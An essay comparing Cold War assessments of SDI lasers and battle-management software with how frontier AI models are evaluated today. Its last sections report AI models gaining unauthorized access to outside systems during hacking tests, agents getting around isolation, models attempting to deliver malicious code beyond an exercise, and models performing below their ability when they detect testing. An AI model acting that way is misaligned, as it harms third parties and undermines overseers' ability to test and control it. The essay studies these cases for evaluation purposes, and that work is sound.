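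Other designs had different problems. A laser on the ground could bounce visible light off mirrors in space, and because visible light has a shorter wavelength, a five-meter mirror could focus it to a spot half a meter wide. But only about a tenth of the power would remain after the light passed through the air and reflected off two mirrors, so each beam would need a 400-megawatt laser on a mountaintop. The system would also need about 100 of the smaller mirrors in orbit and a way to distinguish the missile's body from its much larger flame.

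### A ceiling for the X-ray laser

To set an upper limit for Excalibur, the X-ray laser at Livermore, Carter started with the energy of the bomb that would power it. A one-megaton bomb releases about 4 billion megajoules. He assumed that at most a few percent could end up in the beam, and rounded this to 100 million megajoules.

Mirrors cannot aim X-rays, so the designers would have to shape the beam by placing long, thin rods of laser material around the bomb. A thinner rod makes a narrower beam, but only until diffraction begins to widen it again. For rods five meters long and a wavelength of one nanometer, a round number that Carter used in place of the secret one, the narrowest beam comes from a rod about 0.06 millimeters thick and spreads by 20 millionths of a radian. At 10,000 kilometers, that beam would deposit about 300 kilojoules per square centimeter over a spot 200 meters wide,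 while Carter estimated that 20 kilojoules per square centimeter would be enough to break a missile.

The physics therefore allowed a lethal X-ray laser, but Carter still doubted that it would make a good missile defense. Its X-rays would not travel far through air, so a missile would be safe below roughly 80 kilometers, and a fast-burning missile could finish its burn at about that height. The United States would also need about one bomb in orbit for every Soviet missile. Livermore's scientists knew far more than Carter about how the laser was performing, but if his assumptions were sound, it could not exceed his limit whatever they knew.

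### What Carter concluded

Carter's main conclusion was that the prospect of a perfect or near-perfect defense of American society was "so remote that it should not serve as the basis of public expectation" or of national policy. He counted a defense as near-perfect if it let through no more than 100 megatons, about 1 percent of the Soviet arsenal. This standard was generous, since by his account just five megatons over the ten largest cities could kill several million people.

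Carter said this was a technical judgment, because nobody could prove that future inventions would fail. He based it not only on the number of satellites but also on the Soviet Union's likely response. The Soviets had cheaper ways to respond, would try very hard to avoid being disarmed, and could deliver nuclear weapons by bomber or cruise missile instead. He did not reject more modest defenses, such as one to protect American missile silos. He called their wisdom "controversial" and set out the arguments for and against them.

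### The objections

The Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw the paper, citing serious errors. Warner listed three groups of technical critics: the Defense Department's study team on missile defense technology, the Los Alamos laboratory, and the physicists Robert Jastrow, William Nierenberg and Frederick Seitz, who wrote to the senator who chaired the strategic forces subcommittee.

The best account of the Pentagon's side comes from Simon Worden, an Air Force officer who had served on the study team's staff and then worked for SDIO's director. His letter appeared in *Strategic Defense Initiative* (1986), a page of correspondence in Physics Today. Worden wrote that Livermore, Los Alamos and several contractors had all found the paper seriously flawed, and that one contractor had compiled a consensus critique. That critique was classified, so the public could not easily compare it with Carter's figures.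 Worden also complained that OTA's reviewers, who stood by Carter, had produced a one-page summary that answered none of the technical points.

He did describe one of those points. Carter had assumed that twice as many missiles would require twice as many lasers. Worden said the number of lasers needed grows only with the square root of the number of missiles added, and that Richard Garwin, a physicist and prominent critic of SDI, had confirmed this.

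A larger fleet has more satellites over the missile fields, and each can fire at closer targets. Halving the distance cuts the time needed to destroy a missile to a quarter. Together, these effects let a fleet twice as large destroy about four times as many missiles. Doubling the Soviet arsenal would therefore raise Carter's fleet from 160 lasers to about 230 instead of 320, and making the missiles six times harder would raise it to about 390 instead of 960. The real saving would be somewhat smaller, because Carter's satellites orbited 1,000 kilometers up and could never get closer to a missile than that.

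This objection seems good. Carter had noticed that a denser fleet could shoot from closer range, but he treated the effect on the total as negligible. However, the rule works only if the missiles are spread out. If the Soviet Union put its new missiles in one place, most satellites within range would still have to fire from far away, however many there were. The fleet would again have to grow in proportion to the number of missiles, and Carter's figure of 500 for that case would still hold.

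Worden also pointed out that Garwin had helped write a report for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group opposed to SDI. The report estimated that 2,400 lasers would be needed against the existing Soviet force, a figure Garwin later cut to 79. Worden was right to raise such a large correction, but the error wasn't Carter's. Carter's estimate for slow-burning missiles like the SS-18 was 90, which is close to Garwin's revised figure if the two men assumed similar lasers.

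Jastrow raised a different problem in the same issue of Physics Today, where he and Garwin continued to argue about how much payload a missile would lose to shielding. He calculated that eight tons of shielding over a whole SS-18 would use up the payload of all ten warheads. Garwin's figure was about three warheads, but he shielded only the first stage. Two correspondents from MIT checked both calculations and sided with Jastrow, since it makes little sense to leave the upper stage unshielded. If Jastrow is right, hardening is much less worthwhile for the Soviet Union than Carter's table suggests.

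The number of warheads a missile loses to shielding depends on the shield's thickness. Jastrow's calculation spreads eight tons over 300 square meters, or about 2.4 grams per square centimeter. The hardened missile Carter described had a coat of one gram per square centimeter. With that figure, Jastrow's own equation gives a loss of about four warheads out of ten. That is a significant loss, but a country facing a laser defense might well accept it.

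Carter analyzed only the boost phase in detail, while the study team wanted several layers of defense. The team's public summary, the Department of Defense's *The Strategic Defense Initiative* (1984), gave the example of three layers that each let through 10 percent of the warheads that reach it, for a total of 0.1 percent. In the largest attack the team considered, 30 of 30,000 warheads would get through. The total is very sensitive to each layer's rate, and if each let through 20 percent, 240 warheads would arrive. The layers also affect one another. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out in 1985 that each missile that survives its boost phase may release hundreds of warheads and decoys for the later layers to sort out.

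### How Carter's figures held up

Official opinion had been more hopeful before Carter wrote. GAO's *DOD's Space-Based Laser Program* (1982) described lasers as the most mature type of beam weapon and said that a constellation of them in space had the potential to provide a credible defense against aircraft and missiles. Carter's numbers don't contradict this, since "potential" is a loose term, but they show how much would have to go right for such a defense to work.

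The study team was also more cautious than its closing remarks suggest. Although it called the challenges "great but not insurmountable," it expected the critical issues to need 10 to 20 years of research and admitted that nobody had worked out how to protect the satellites from attack. Carter could have agreed with much of this. He and the team disagreed mostly about what the public should expect in the meantime.

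In 1987 the American Physical Society, the main association of American physicists, published its own 424-page study of beam weapons. According to *Debate on APS Directed-Energy Weapons Study* (Canavan, Bloembergen and Patel, 1987), the society's group concluded that "a decade or more of intensive research" would be needed before anyone could even make an informed decision about whether such weapons could work. Gregory Canavan of Los Alamos, who had helped write the laboratory's critique of Carter, published a more optimistic paper the next month.

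Seitz then told members of Congress that the physicists' errors always made SDI look further off than it was. One article claimed that the physicists had overstated the electric power needed to maintain the satellites by a factor of 30, but according to Physics Today (1987), their estimate and Canavan's differed by a factor of about two. Both sides in these disputes accused each other of large errors, which usually turned out to be smaller than claimed when someone checked them.

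By then SDIO had also changed its plans. In Physics Today's *Postscript* (1987), the head of the committee that reviewed the physicists' study noted that SDIO was now emphasizing weapons that destroy missiles by collision, and planned to use beam weapons mainly to tell warheads from decoys. This supports Carter's doubts about beam weapons in the near term. It also confirms his warning that the favored technology was likely to change. Such changes limit how long any assessment of particular weapons stays useful.

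Carter's method was strongest on questions that the laws of physics could settle and weakest where he had to guess what engineers or Soviet planners would do. In 1985 the Office of Technology Assessment noted that experts err in such guesses by being both too pessimistic and too optimistic. Admiral William Leahy told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off. Ten years later David Sarnoff, head of the electronics company RCA, took it for granted that ships, aircraft and even cars would run on nuclear power before 1980.

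### What AI evaluators can use instead of physics

Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is the closest AI equivalent to the power of Carter's laser. Outsiders can often estimate it even when the developer keeps it secret. If a company runs 10,000 chips for 90 days, each chip can do 10^15 operations a second, and the company keeps them busy 40 percent of the time, the total is about 3 × 10^25 operations. That is above the 10^25 at which European Union law presumes that a general-purpose model has capabilities serious enough to pose a systemic risk.

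Compute is useful because researchers have found that a model's average error in predicting text falls along a smooth curve as developers add compute and data. But nobody has a formula for converting prediction error into the ability to break into a company's network, as Carter could divide a missile's hardness by the beam's intensity to get the number of seconds needed to destroy it. Developers also keep finding ways to get more from the same number of operations, and they spend more of their compute on letting a model reason at length after training, so an evaluator can learn less than before from an estimate of the original training run.

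Evaluators therefore rely on trends across models. The best-known trend comes from METR, which timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and gave the same tasks to a series of AI models in a study published in March 2025. For each model, METR estimated a "time horizon", which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had a time horizon of about 50 minutes, and the time horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

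This trend describes past results and may not continue, though it is easy to check. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 nine months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a seven-month doubling time would have put the newer model's time horizon at about two hours, less than half METR's estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes. But METR had few tasks long enough to challenge Opus 4.5, and its margin of error ran from under two hours to over 20 hours, so the trend may still have been right.

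### Ceilings and floors

Carter used optics to calculate an upper limit on a particular laser's performance. A capability test gives an evaluator only a lower limit, because it shows that a model can do at least as well as it did on the test. The difference matters a lot to an assessor, since a lower limit doesn't rule out better performance.

A model's test score depends on how the tester uses the model. The tester can word the request better, give the model a web browser or a place to run code, let it try many times, or train it briefly on similar tasks. Tom Davidson and colleagues reviewed such improvements in 2023 and found that most of them raised scores on the relevant tests by as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some by more than a twentyfold increase would have. All of them cost little compared with training a new model, and users may discover more of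 them long after a model's release. A model may also perform below its ability when it detects that it is being tested.

Carter wanted to know whether a promised benefit was realistic, and an upper limit on performance is very helpful for that. If the best possible laser is not good enough, the assessor doesn't need to know how far the engineers have got. An evaluator who wants to show that an AI model is too weak to be dangerous also needs an upper limit, but tests only establish the minimum the model can do. The evaluator can make that minimum more informative by removing safeguards, supplying good tools and working hard to get the model's best performance, and can also set the warning level well below the point of real danger. These steps leave a margin for error, but they don't establish how large the margin needs to be.

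### How far the estimates have been off

People have underestimated AI capabilities by wide margins. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters how likely it was that an AI system would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI specialists gave an average chance of 8.6 percent, and generalists with strong forecasting records gave 2.3 percent. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached the standard in July 2025. Developers can also misjudge their own systems, as OpenAI did in July 2026 when it relied on isolation that its agents got around.

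People also err in the other direction, especially when they infer how useful a model is from what it can do. In early 2025 METR ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers working on software projects they knew well, and randomly allowed or barred AI tools for each of 246 tasks. The programmers expected the tools to make them 24 percent faster and afterwards believed they had been 20 percent faster, but they took 19 percent longer when they could use AI. The models of the time did well on programming tests with clear instructions and automatic scoring, while the programmers were working in large, old projects with many unwritten rules.

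## Why OTA doubted that missile defense software could be trusted

Carter could use the laws of optics to set an upper limit on a laser's performance, but computer science offers no way to calculate how often a large program will fail. When Congress asked OTA whether anyone could write dependable software for SDI, OTA's analysts had to judge something they could not calculate. OTA had already faced that difficulty in its 1979 study, *The Effects of Nuclear War*.

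### Effects that nobody could calculate

For its 1979 study, OTA examined attacks ranging from a single weapon on one city to an all-out exchange. Blast damage was fairly easy to estimate because it depends mostly on the size and height of the explosion. Fire damage also depends on the weather and on how houses are built. Military planners wanted to be sure of destroying their targets, so they counted blast damage and ignored fire damage. OTA warned that the real damage would therefore probably exceed the planners' figures. For a Soviet attack on American missile silos, in which most deaths would come from fallout, OTA estimated 2 million to 20 million deaths in the first 30 days. The range was so wide because nobody could know which way the wind would blow or how many people would find shelter.

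OTA also told Congress that the effects nobody could calculate were at least as important as the ones people had tried to calculate. It could not say how many survivors would die because hospitals had run out of drugs, or whether factories would start producing again before stocks ran out. It described these problems in words and commissioned a short story about refugees crowding into Charlottesville, Virginia, to help readers picture them.

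In their 1988 study of the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), OTA's analysts gave no numerical probability that the software would fail, but they explained at length why they did not trust the numbers other people used.

### What OTA meant by failure

In the more advanced SDI designs, computers would have tracked hundreds of thousands of objects and decided which weapons to fire at which targets, with little or no human help once a battle began. Other parts of the system might have made up for a software failure in one kind of satellite, but not for a failure of the battle management software, which coordinated everything else. The Office of Technology Assessment therefore concentrated on the battle management software.

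Both sides in the debate agreed that the software would contain errors. They disagreed about whether it would fail catastrophically, and they didn't all define catastrophic failure the same way. OTA chose a technical definition, a fall in performance to 10 percent or less of what was expected. A defense designed to destroy 10,000 warheads would fail catastrophically if it stopped only 1,000. OTA admitted that the 10 percent figure was arbitrary. A defense that stopped 2,000 would not meet the definition, even though 8,000 warheads would get through.

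OTA borrowed its definition of trustworthiness from David Parnas, a computer scientist at Queen's University in Ontario who sat on its advisory panel. He defined it as confidence that the probability of a catastrophic flaw is acceptably low. An assessor might say, for example, that the probability of an unacceptable flaw remaining after testing is less than 1 in 1,000. OTA noted that the measure was new and that nobody had published data to support it.

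Trustworthiness in this sense differs from correctness, which means that a program meets its specification. A correct program can still fail in a war that the specification's writers did not imagine. A program can also be trustworthy despite containing many errors, if none of them matters much.

### Why the usual measures did not settle the question

Designers and maintainers of telephone switches at AT&T Bell Laboratories told Congress that their software had about one error per thousand lines when it first went into service, even after extensive testing. Estimates of the size of SDI's battle management software ran from 7 million to 60 million lines, so the same error rate would have meant 7,000 to 60,000 errors. But errors differ in severity. A single one could make the system lose track of every missile, while thousands of others might only misspell words on a screen. Parnas wrote that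 error statistics "make excellent diversions but they do not matter." He thought developers could not find every serious error before the software's first real use.

Engineers usually describe the reliability of hardware by its mean time between failures. Their models often assume that parts fail at random and independently, so replacing a failed part fixes the problem. Software, which doesn't wear out, fails when a particular input arrives while the program is in a particular state, and a fresh copy will fail the same way. One component's failure is also likely to cause others. Once programmers correct the error, the program is different and the old failure data no longer apply. Even an accurate mean time between failures would have been little help for a battle lasting half an hour, since it can count a brief pause and a complete collapse equally.

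Backup computers help with some failures, but they need software too. The space shuttle carried four identical computers running the same flight software, and a fifth running a different program in case the four failed. Before one early launch, the backup program could not synchronize with the others, and NASA postponed the flight for a day with 20 minutes left in the countdown.

Testers also could not try every possible input. John Shore, another member of OTA's panel, calculated that testing an eight-digit calculator's addition program on every pair of numbers, at one sum per second, would take about 1.3 billion years. His figure fits if each number can be positive or negative, which gives about 4 × 10^16 pairs. A computer that tried a billion sums a second could finish in about 15 months, but adding a third number would multiply the time by 200 million. SDI's software would have had to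 handle sensor readings on hundreds of thousands of objects.

Computer scientists can sometimes prove that a program meets its specification without trying every input. Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of a large operating system at IBM, pointed out that someone must still write a complete and consistent specification, which is the hardest part of the job. For SDI, that would have required knowing in advance what Soviet missiles and nuclear explosions would do to the sensors.

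SDIO put much of its hope in simulation. By OTA's count in 1987, about $78 million of the $276 million in SDIO's battle management program was for simulation, and $2.5 million was for developing new techniques to make software more dependable.

Engineers normally validate a simulator by checking its predictions against the real thing. A pilot, for example, can fly the aircraft and see whether the flight simulator was right. For SDI the real thing was a nuclear war, and OTA could not see how anyone would collect real data on a mass missile launch, the interference from many nuclear explosions, or the countermeasures the Soviet Union would choose. Repeated failures in a simulator would have been good evidence against the software. Successes would have given some confidence in it, but nobody could have measured how much.

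### How many successful tests would be enough

If realistic tests had been possible, elementary statistics would have given the number required. Suppose that the software fails in a fraction p of battles. The chance that it passes one test is then 1 − p, and the chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. An assessor who has seen n successes and no failures can exclude a failure rate of p or more, with confidence 1 − a, if

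(1 − p)^n ≤ a

Solving for n gives n ≥ ln a / ln(1 − p). For 95 percent confidence, a is 0.05, and the answer is close to 3 divided by p:

| Failure rate to exclude | Tests needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |

The 95 percent means that software with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or worse would pass 2,995 tests in a row no more than 5 percent of the time. It doesn't mean that the software has a 95 percent chance of being good. Parnas and two colleagues published much the same calculation in a 1990 article on safety-critical software.

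The formula works only if the tests are independent and representative, which means that testers must draw them at random from the battles the system might face, in proportion to their likelihood. OTA set similar conditions for measuring trustworthiness. Testers would have to know the set of possible inputs and internal states, sample from it at random, and be able to recognize a catastrophic result. They would also have to come close to reproducing a nuclear environment.

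SDI could not have supplied such tests. Live trials of earlier systems had been few and small. Testers of SAFEGUARD, an American missile defense system of the 1970s, fired one or two missiles at a time at a test version on Kwajalein, in the Pacific. The Navy fired 20 target missiles in an operational evaluation of AEGIS, its ship defense system. Some were fired simultaneously, so the evaluation covered fewer than 20 scenarios. It still revealed several software errors, which cost about $450,000 to fix.

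A simulator could easily have run 3,000 battles, but all of them would have rested on its builders' assumptions, and running more battles would not have exposed a wrong assumption. The Soviet Union would have chosen how to attack, and had every reason to choose an attack that the Americans had not simulated. Programmers would also have had to change the software to keep up with new Soviet weapons, and after each significant change the count of successful tests would have gone back to zero.

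### Comparing SDI with systems people already trusted

People trust some very large programs that nobody has tested exhaustively or proved correct, so OTA looked for what such systems have in common. It listed seven characteristics and checked for them in SDI, SAFEGUARD and the American telephone network. SAFEGUARD had been in service in North Dakota for only a few months and had never been used in combat. SDI's supporters often cited the telephone network. Solomon Buchsbaum, a Bell Laboratories executive and former chair of the White House Science Council, had told the Senate that the network was the existing system most relevant to SDI.

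| Reason for trust | Telephone network | SAFEGUARD | SDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and heavy use, including misuse | Yes | No | No |
| Operating conditions that engineers can predict | Yes | No | No |
| Failures that cost users little | Yes | No | No |
| Stable requirements | Yes | Yes | No |
| Familiar earlier systems to build on | Yes | Yes | No |
| Simple design | Yes | Uncertain | Unknown |
| Disciplined development | Yes | Yes | Unknown |

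The telephone network had proved reliable by carrying calls every day, even when lines broke or too many people dialed at once. Its engineers could measure the traffic and had designed the signals themselves, so a switch rarely received anything they hadn't planned for. When a switch failed, they could route calls around it while they repaired it, and callers who were cut off could dial again. If a new model of switch worked badly, they could reinstall the old one. By contrast, SDI's first real use would have been in a nuclear war, and it would probably never have been used again. Any warheads that got through because of a software error would have landed long before a programmer could find the error.

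OTA considered requirements stable if customers did not keep changing their minds about what the software must do. Its example of unstable requirements was the combat software for a new class of Navy destroyers. A year into the work, the buyers asked for active electronic warfare, such as jamming, and a year later they dropped it. On the first ship's maiden voyage, its commander reported that software deficiencies prevented the ship from performing its function. The Soviet Union would have partly controlled how often SDI's requirements changed.

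SAFEGUARD did better than SDI on predecessors because its designers could learn from a long series of earlier systems. The series began with devices for aiming anti-aircraft guns in the Second World War, one of which eventually reached a 90 percent success rate against German V-1 flying bombs, and continued through several generations of Nike missiles. Each system usually changed only one or two components of the previous one. All that experience concerned the last part of a warhead's flight, and nobody had built a defense for the boost phase. OTA could not judge SDI on the last two rows because SDIO had no software design or development process.

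The table is a good argument, but OTA drew its seven characteristics from experience and did not weight them. They are reasons to trust a system, and a system that lacked all of them might still work the first time. OTA showed that Congress would have had almost none of the usual evidence that SDI's software worked. That was enough to answer Buchsbaum's comparison, because the telephone network had all seven characteristics and SDI had none that anyone could confirm.

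### Finding 7 and SDIO's reply

OTA told Congress in Finding 7, one of nine principal findings, that there might always be unanswerable questions about how dependable the software was and how far to trust any estimate of its dependability. It judged that there was "a significant probability (i.e., one large enough to take seriously)" that the system would fail catastrophically the first time the country used it in a real war. The system might not even pass the more realistic peacetime tests, OTA added, because the software would be so complex, its requirements would keep changing, and the technology it controlled would be so new. OTA thought better software engineering was unlikely to change this in the foreseeable future.

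SDIO officials replied that the software problems would be manageable and adequate testing possible. They pointed out that the United States had deployed other weapons without testing them as complete systems, including AEGIS and Minuteman, the country's main land-based missile.

This last point has some merit, since both superpowers, as OTA acknowledged, already relied on nuclear forces that neither had tested in war. But Minuteman missiles fly independently of one another, so the Air Force could launch them one at a time and learn a good deal about the whole force. AEGIS is a weaker example for SDIO because OTA thought its success was still not fully established, even though it was probably the most advanced system the Defense Department had deployed.

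SDIO argued more convincingly that even a defense the United States was unsure of could deter the Soviet Union, which might hesitate to attack if it could not be certain the defense would fail. OTA accepted that, for this reason, a future Congress might trust software that had passed every peacetime test. It thought the risk of failure might even seem acceptable for the modest first phase, because that system would have had little effect on the strategic balance. But it advised against basing a major change in nuclear strategy on a defense in which the country had little confidence.

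The wording of Finding 7 was itself disputed. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Says ‘Star Wars’ Wouldn’t Work*, a news brief based on a Washington Post story, reported that the system "likely" would fail catastrophically. It also reported OTA as saying that developers probably could not produce the necessary software in the foreseeable future. In the published report, OTA had attributed the opinion about software to others, though it added that no new development contradicted them. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* (1989) complained that the press had mistaken a statistician's phrase for a prediction of failure.

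Heritage was right that OTA never said failure was likely. Heritage's explanation is less convincing, because a statistician would normally have given a number, and OTA had just spent a chapter explaining why it had none. OTA's phrase could describe a 10 percent chance of failure or a 60 percent chance. That vagueness honestly reflected what OTA knew, but it made the finding easy to exaggerate.

### Parnas, the Eastport group and Heritage

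In 1985 SDIO appointed a panel of computer experts to advise it on battle management. Parnas was a member, but he resigned in June and explained why in a series of short essays published later that year.

Parnas started from the difference between software and other engineering. If a bridge holds ten tons and twelve tons, an engineer can be confident that it holds eleven, because a small change in load makes only a small change in stress. A program has an enormous number of separate states, and one wrong digit can drastically change its behavior, so success with one input is weak evidence about the next. Programmers compensate by putting software into use and fixing it as it fails. SDI software could not have been used under realistic conditions before a battle or repaired during one, and its programmers would have had to plan for targets and weapons whose characteristics they didn't know.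 Parnas reviewed the proposed remedies, including artificial intelligence and mathematical proof, and expected none of them to remove the difficulty.

The Eastport Study Group finished its work without Parnas, but its *Summer Study 1985* (1985) agreed with him on much. The group accepted that the software would contain errors and that nobody could test a missile defense at full scale short of war. It also thought the designs that SDIO's contractors had shown it were not feasible, because the software was too sophisticated and no one could test it adequately. But it blamed this on the contractors, who had worked out the sensors and weapons first and treated the software as something to add later.

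The panel proposed building the defense from small groups of sensors and weapons that could fight on their own. Like army units, the groups would send summaries up a chain of command and need few detailed orders from above. Two groups might sometimes shoot at the same missile, but the panel estimated from a preliminary analysis that this would require only about 20 percent more shots than perfect coordination, which it considered worthwhile for simpler software. Testers could then try one group at a time and infer how the whole system would perform. The panel compared this with testing the strategic missile force. If one type of missile hits its target in 16 of 20 tests, planners can use that proportion to predict the results of a full attack, because one missile's malfunction does not generally cause another's.

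The inference depends on the groups failing independently. Suppose ten groups each fail in one battle in ten. If they fail independently, all ten will fail together in one battle in ten billion. If every failure comes from a flaw that all ten share, they will fail together in one battle in ten. Tests on a single group would give the same result in both cases.

The Eastport panel knew that shared flaws were a danger, and wanted different vendors to supply different groups with different hardware and software. This would probably have helped, but only to a limited extent, because people who solve the same problem tend to make mistakes in the same places. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which 27 students separately wrote a small antimissile program to the same specification. The programs rarely failed in a million tests, but several of them failed on the same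 test far more often than they would have by chance.

In January 1990, a shared flaw disrupted the telephone network itself. AT&T's long-distance switches were running a recent update with an error in the code for recovering from faults. When one switch restarted after a minor problem, its messages caused neighboring switches to restart, and these did the same to others. Roughly half of the calls on the network failed for about nine hours. Each switch was a separate machine with its own computer, as the Eastport panel wanted its battle groups to be, but they all ran the same code and exchanged messages.

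OTA had other doubts about decentralization. A group that receives less information from its neighbors has to do more itself, such as telling warheads from decoys, which makes its software more complicated. Designing a reliable way for groups to exchange a little tracking data is also nearly as hard as designing a way to exchange a lot. OTA noted that the analysis behind the 20 percent figure was not available. The Eastport panel conceded that some coordination would still be necessary. In the midcourse phase, for example, the defense would need to consider all the incoming warheads together to keep any one area from being overwhelmed. The panel admitted that testers could not test this software directly and would have to rely on simulations.

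Four years later, the Heritage Foundation used the Eastport design to answer OTA. By then SDIO was considering Brilliant Pebbles, a plan for thousands of small interceptors in orbit, each with its own computer and able to operate with little central guidance. Heritage argued that OTA and other critics had attacked a centralized system that no longer had to be built. This was unfair to OTA, which had considered the Eastport design and whose advisory panel included both Parnas and Charles Seitz, one of the design's main authors.

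Heritage also wanted human commanders to authorize the start of any battle, which would reduce the risk of an accidental one but would not improve the software's performance once a battle began. It proposed exhaustive tests against simulated attacks, and argued that these would be realistic because a computer cannot distinguish a simulated attack from a real one and must treat both as real. That is a fair reason to expect the software to respond the same way to the same data, but OTA objected that nobody knew whether the simulated data resembled the data from a real war.

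Parnas and the Eastport panel mainly disagreed about whether testing the parts could substitute for using the whole system. They also had different standards of success. The panel wanted the early deployments only to intercept enough warheads to make Soviet planners less certain of success, a much easier goal for imperfect software than a near-perfect defense. Its advice to simplify the design looks sound, and Brilliant Pebbles might well have avoided many of the errors that a centralized system would have had. But the advice gave Congress no way to find out how many errors remained, or whether the interceptors would all fail together.

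### What later missile defenses have shown

The United States never deployed SDI, and the Clinton administration closed the program in 1993, so OTA's forecast was never tested. Militaries have since used smaller missile defenses in combat, which provides some indirect evidence.

In the 1991 Gulf War, the Army used its Patriot system against Iraqi Scud missiles. Patriot's designers had built it mainly to shoot down aircraft and expected crews to move it often and run it for short periods. Its computer counted time in tenths of a second and multiplied the count by a slightly inaccurate value for one tenth, so its timing error grew the longer it ran. On February 25, a battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, had been running for about 100 hours, and the error had reached a third of a second, long enough for a Scud to travel more than half a kilometer. The radar searched the wrong place for an incoming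 missile, the battery never fired, and the missile killed 28 American soldiers. The Army had already written a correction, which reached Dhahran the next day.

Dhahran is a small example of what OTA feared, because the error did no harm until people used the system in a way its designers had not expected. It also supports OTA's point about the value of learning from use. The Army learned of the problem from Israeli data earlier in the same war and could correct its other batteries, but a Soviet attack lasting half an hour would have left no time for that.

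More recent defenses have done better. In June 2025 Iran fired more than 500 ballistic missiles at Israel over 12 days, and the Israeli military reported interception rates above 80 percent. These results suggest that software can manage a missile defense, which OTA never denied. Israel had used and corrected its systems through years of attacks, and could learn from each salvo before the next. It also faced far fewer missiles at a time than SDI would have.

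The American system most similar to SDI is the Ground-based Midcourse Defense, which has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California to stop a few missiles from a country such as North Korea. It has never been used against a real attack. By the end of 2023 it had hit its target in a little over half of about 20 intercept tests, and hardware caused several of the failures. Even 20 successes in a row would have excluded only failure rates above 14 percent, and only for attacks like those tested. The Pentagon's testing office complained for years that nobody had properly validated the simulations used to cover conditions the tests did not, much as OTA had predicted for SDI.

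President Trump revived the larger ambition in January 2025, when he ordered work on the system now called Golden Dome, which is to include interceptors in orbit. The best-known outside assessments from that year deal with the number of interceptors and their cost. A panel of the American Physical Society estimated that the United States would need more than a thousand orbiting interceptors to counter a single solid-fueled North Korean missile, because most of the satellites would be in the wrong place at any given moment. Carter needed so many lasers for much the same reason. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that a space-based layer able to stop one or two such missiles would cost between $161 billion and $542 billion over 20 years.

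Neither estimate shows whether Golden Dome's software would work in its first battle, and the administration had released too few details for outsiders to judge. The Pentagon's testing office would normally play a large part in deciding whether the trials were realistic, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office's staff by about half in May 2025.

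## Whether tests of frontier AI resemble real use

AI evaluators have large advantages over OTA's analysts. Unlike SDI, a frontier AI model already exists, an evaluator can run it thousands of times, and millions of people give it real work every day. Excluding a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 takes roughly 3,000 trials without a failure. Running that many trials was not feasible for SDI, but it is easy for a short AI task. However, the trials also have to represent the situations the model will meet in use, and AI evaluators find this much harder than running enough trials.

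### OTA's seven reasons for trust, applied to AI

OTA's seven reasons for trusting large programs predate modern AI models, so the verdicts below are inferences from recent evidence. They distinguish public models from internal ones, which a developer runs inside the company, often before release.

| Reason for trust | Public models | Internal models |
|---|---|---|
| Long and heavy use, including misuse | Yes, but briefly for each version | Limited |
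| Operating conditions that engineers can predict | No | Partly |
| Failures that cost users little | Usually | No |
| Stable requirements | No | No |
| Familiar earlier systems to build on | Partly | Partly |
| Simple design | No | No |
| Disciplined development | Partly | Partly |

Public models are used heavily, including by people who try hard to make them misbehave, but most of that experience is with versions the developer will soon replace. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on November 17, about two months after the company documented GPT-6.1. Internal models have far fewer users, and the newest one has almost no record of use.

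A frontier model's operating conditions are much harder to predict than a telephone switch's. Its abilities depend on the prompt, the tools it can use and other connected software, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, and most organizations do not systematically list possible misuses of their models. A developer has more control inside its own network, though it sometimes overestimates that control. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during hacking tests. The models were told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, but someone had misconfigured the tests and the models could reach the internet.

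When a chatbot gives a bad answer, the user can often notice and ask again. An agent that can change files or send messages can do more damage, and internal agents may have wide access and few safeguards. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were running in one of OpenAI's own tests.

Nobody has a fixed list of the tasks a general-purpose model must do, because users keep finding new ones. The rules for testing also change. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models internet access as standard when it tested their hacking skills in July 2026, but according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), this is no longer its standard practice.

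A frontier model's predecessors are a poor guide to how it will behave. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-5.5 never did, GPT-5.6 Sol did in 7 percent of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did in 32 percent. SAFEGUARD's designers, who built on earlier systems in small steps, had a better idea of what to expect.

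The program that runs a model can be fairly short, but the model's behavior comes from billions of numbers set during training, which no engineer can read as code. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), researchers had to train separate classifiers on six models' internal activity to find out whether the models internally distinguished test prompts from real ones.

AI companies can show more evidence of disciplined development than SDIO could in 1988. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes containing models in isolated environments during research, testing them and monitoring them closely during internal use, and adding protections against misuse before release. But the industry also failed to detect the misconfigured hacking tests for months. One of the four break-ins happened in January 2026, and Anthropic did not find it until August.

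Public models therefore do much better than SDI on OTA's list, mainly because people use them so much. Internal models do only slightly better than SDI. This is a problem because developers have to decide whether a model is safe enough to release while it is still internal.

### Easy questions and rare failures

A model can do well on average and still fail in ways that its average score does not show. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 544 questions that most people would find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in families of four close variants, and 18 models were tested. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right every time, across repeated tries and related variants, the same five averaged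 85.8 percent.

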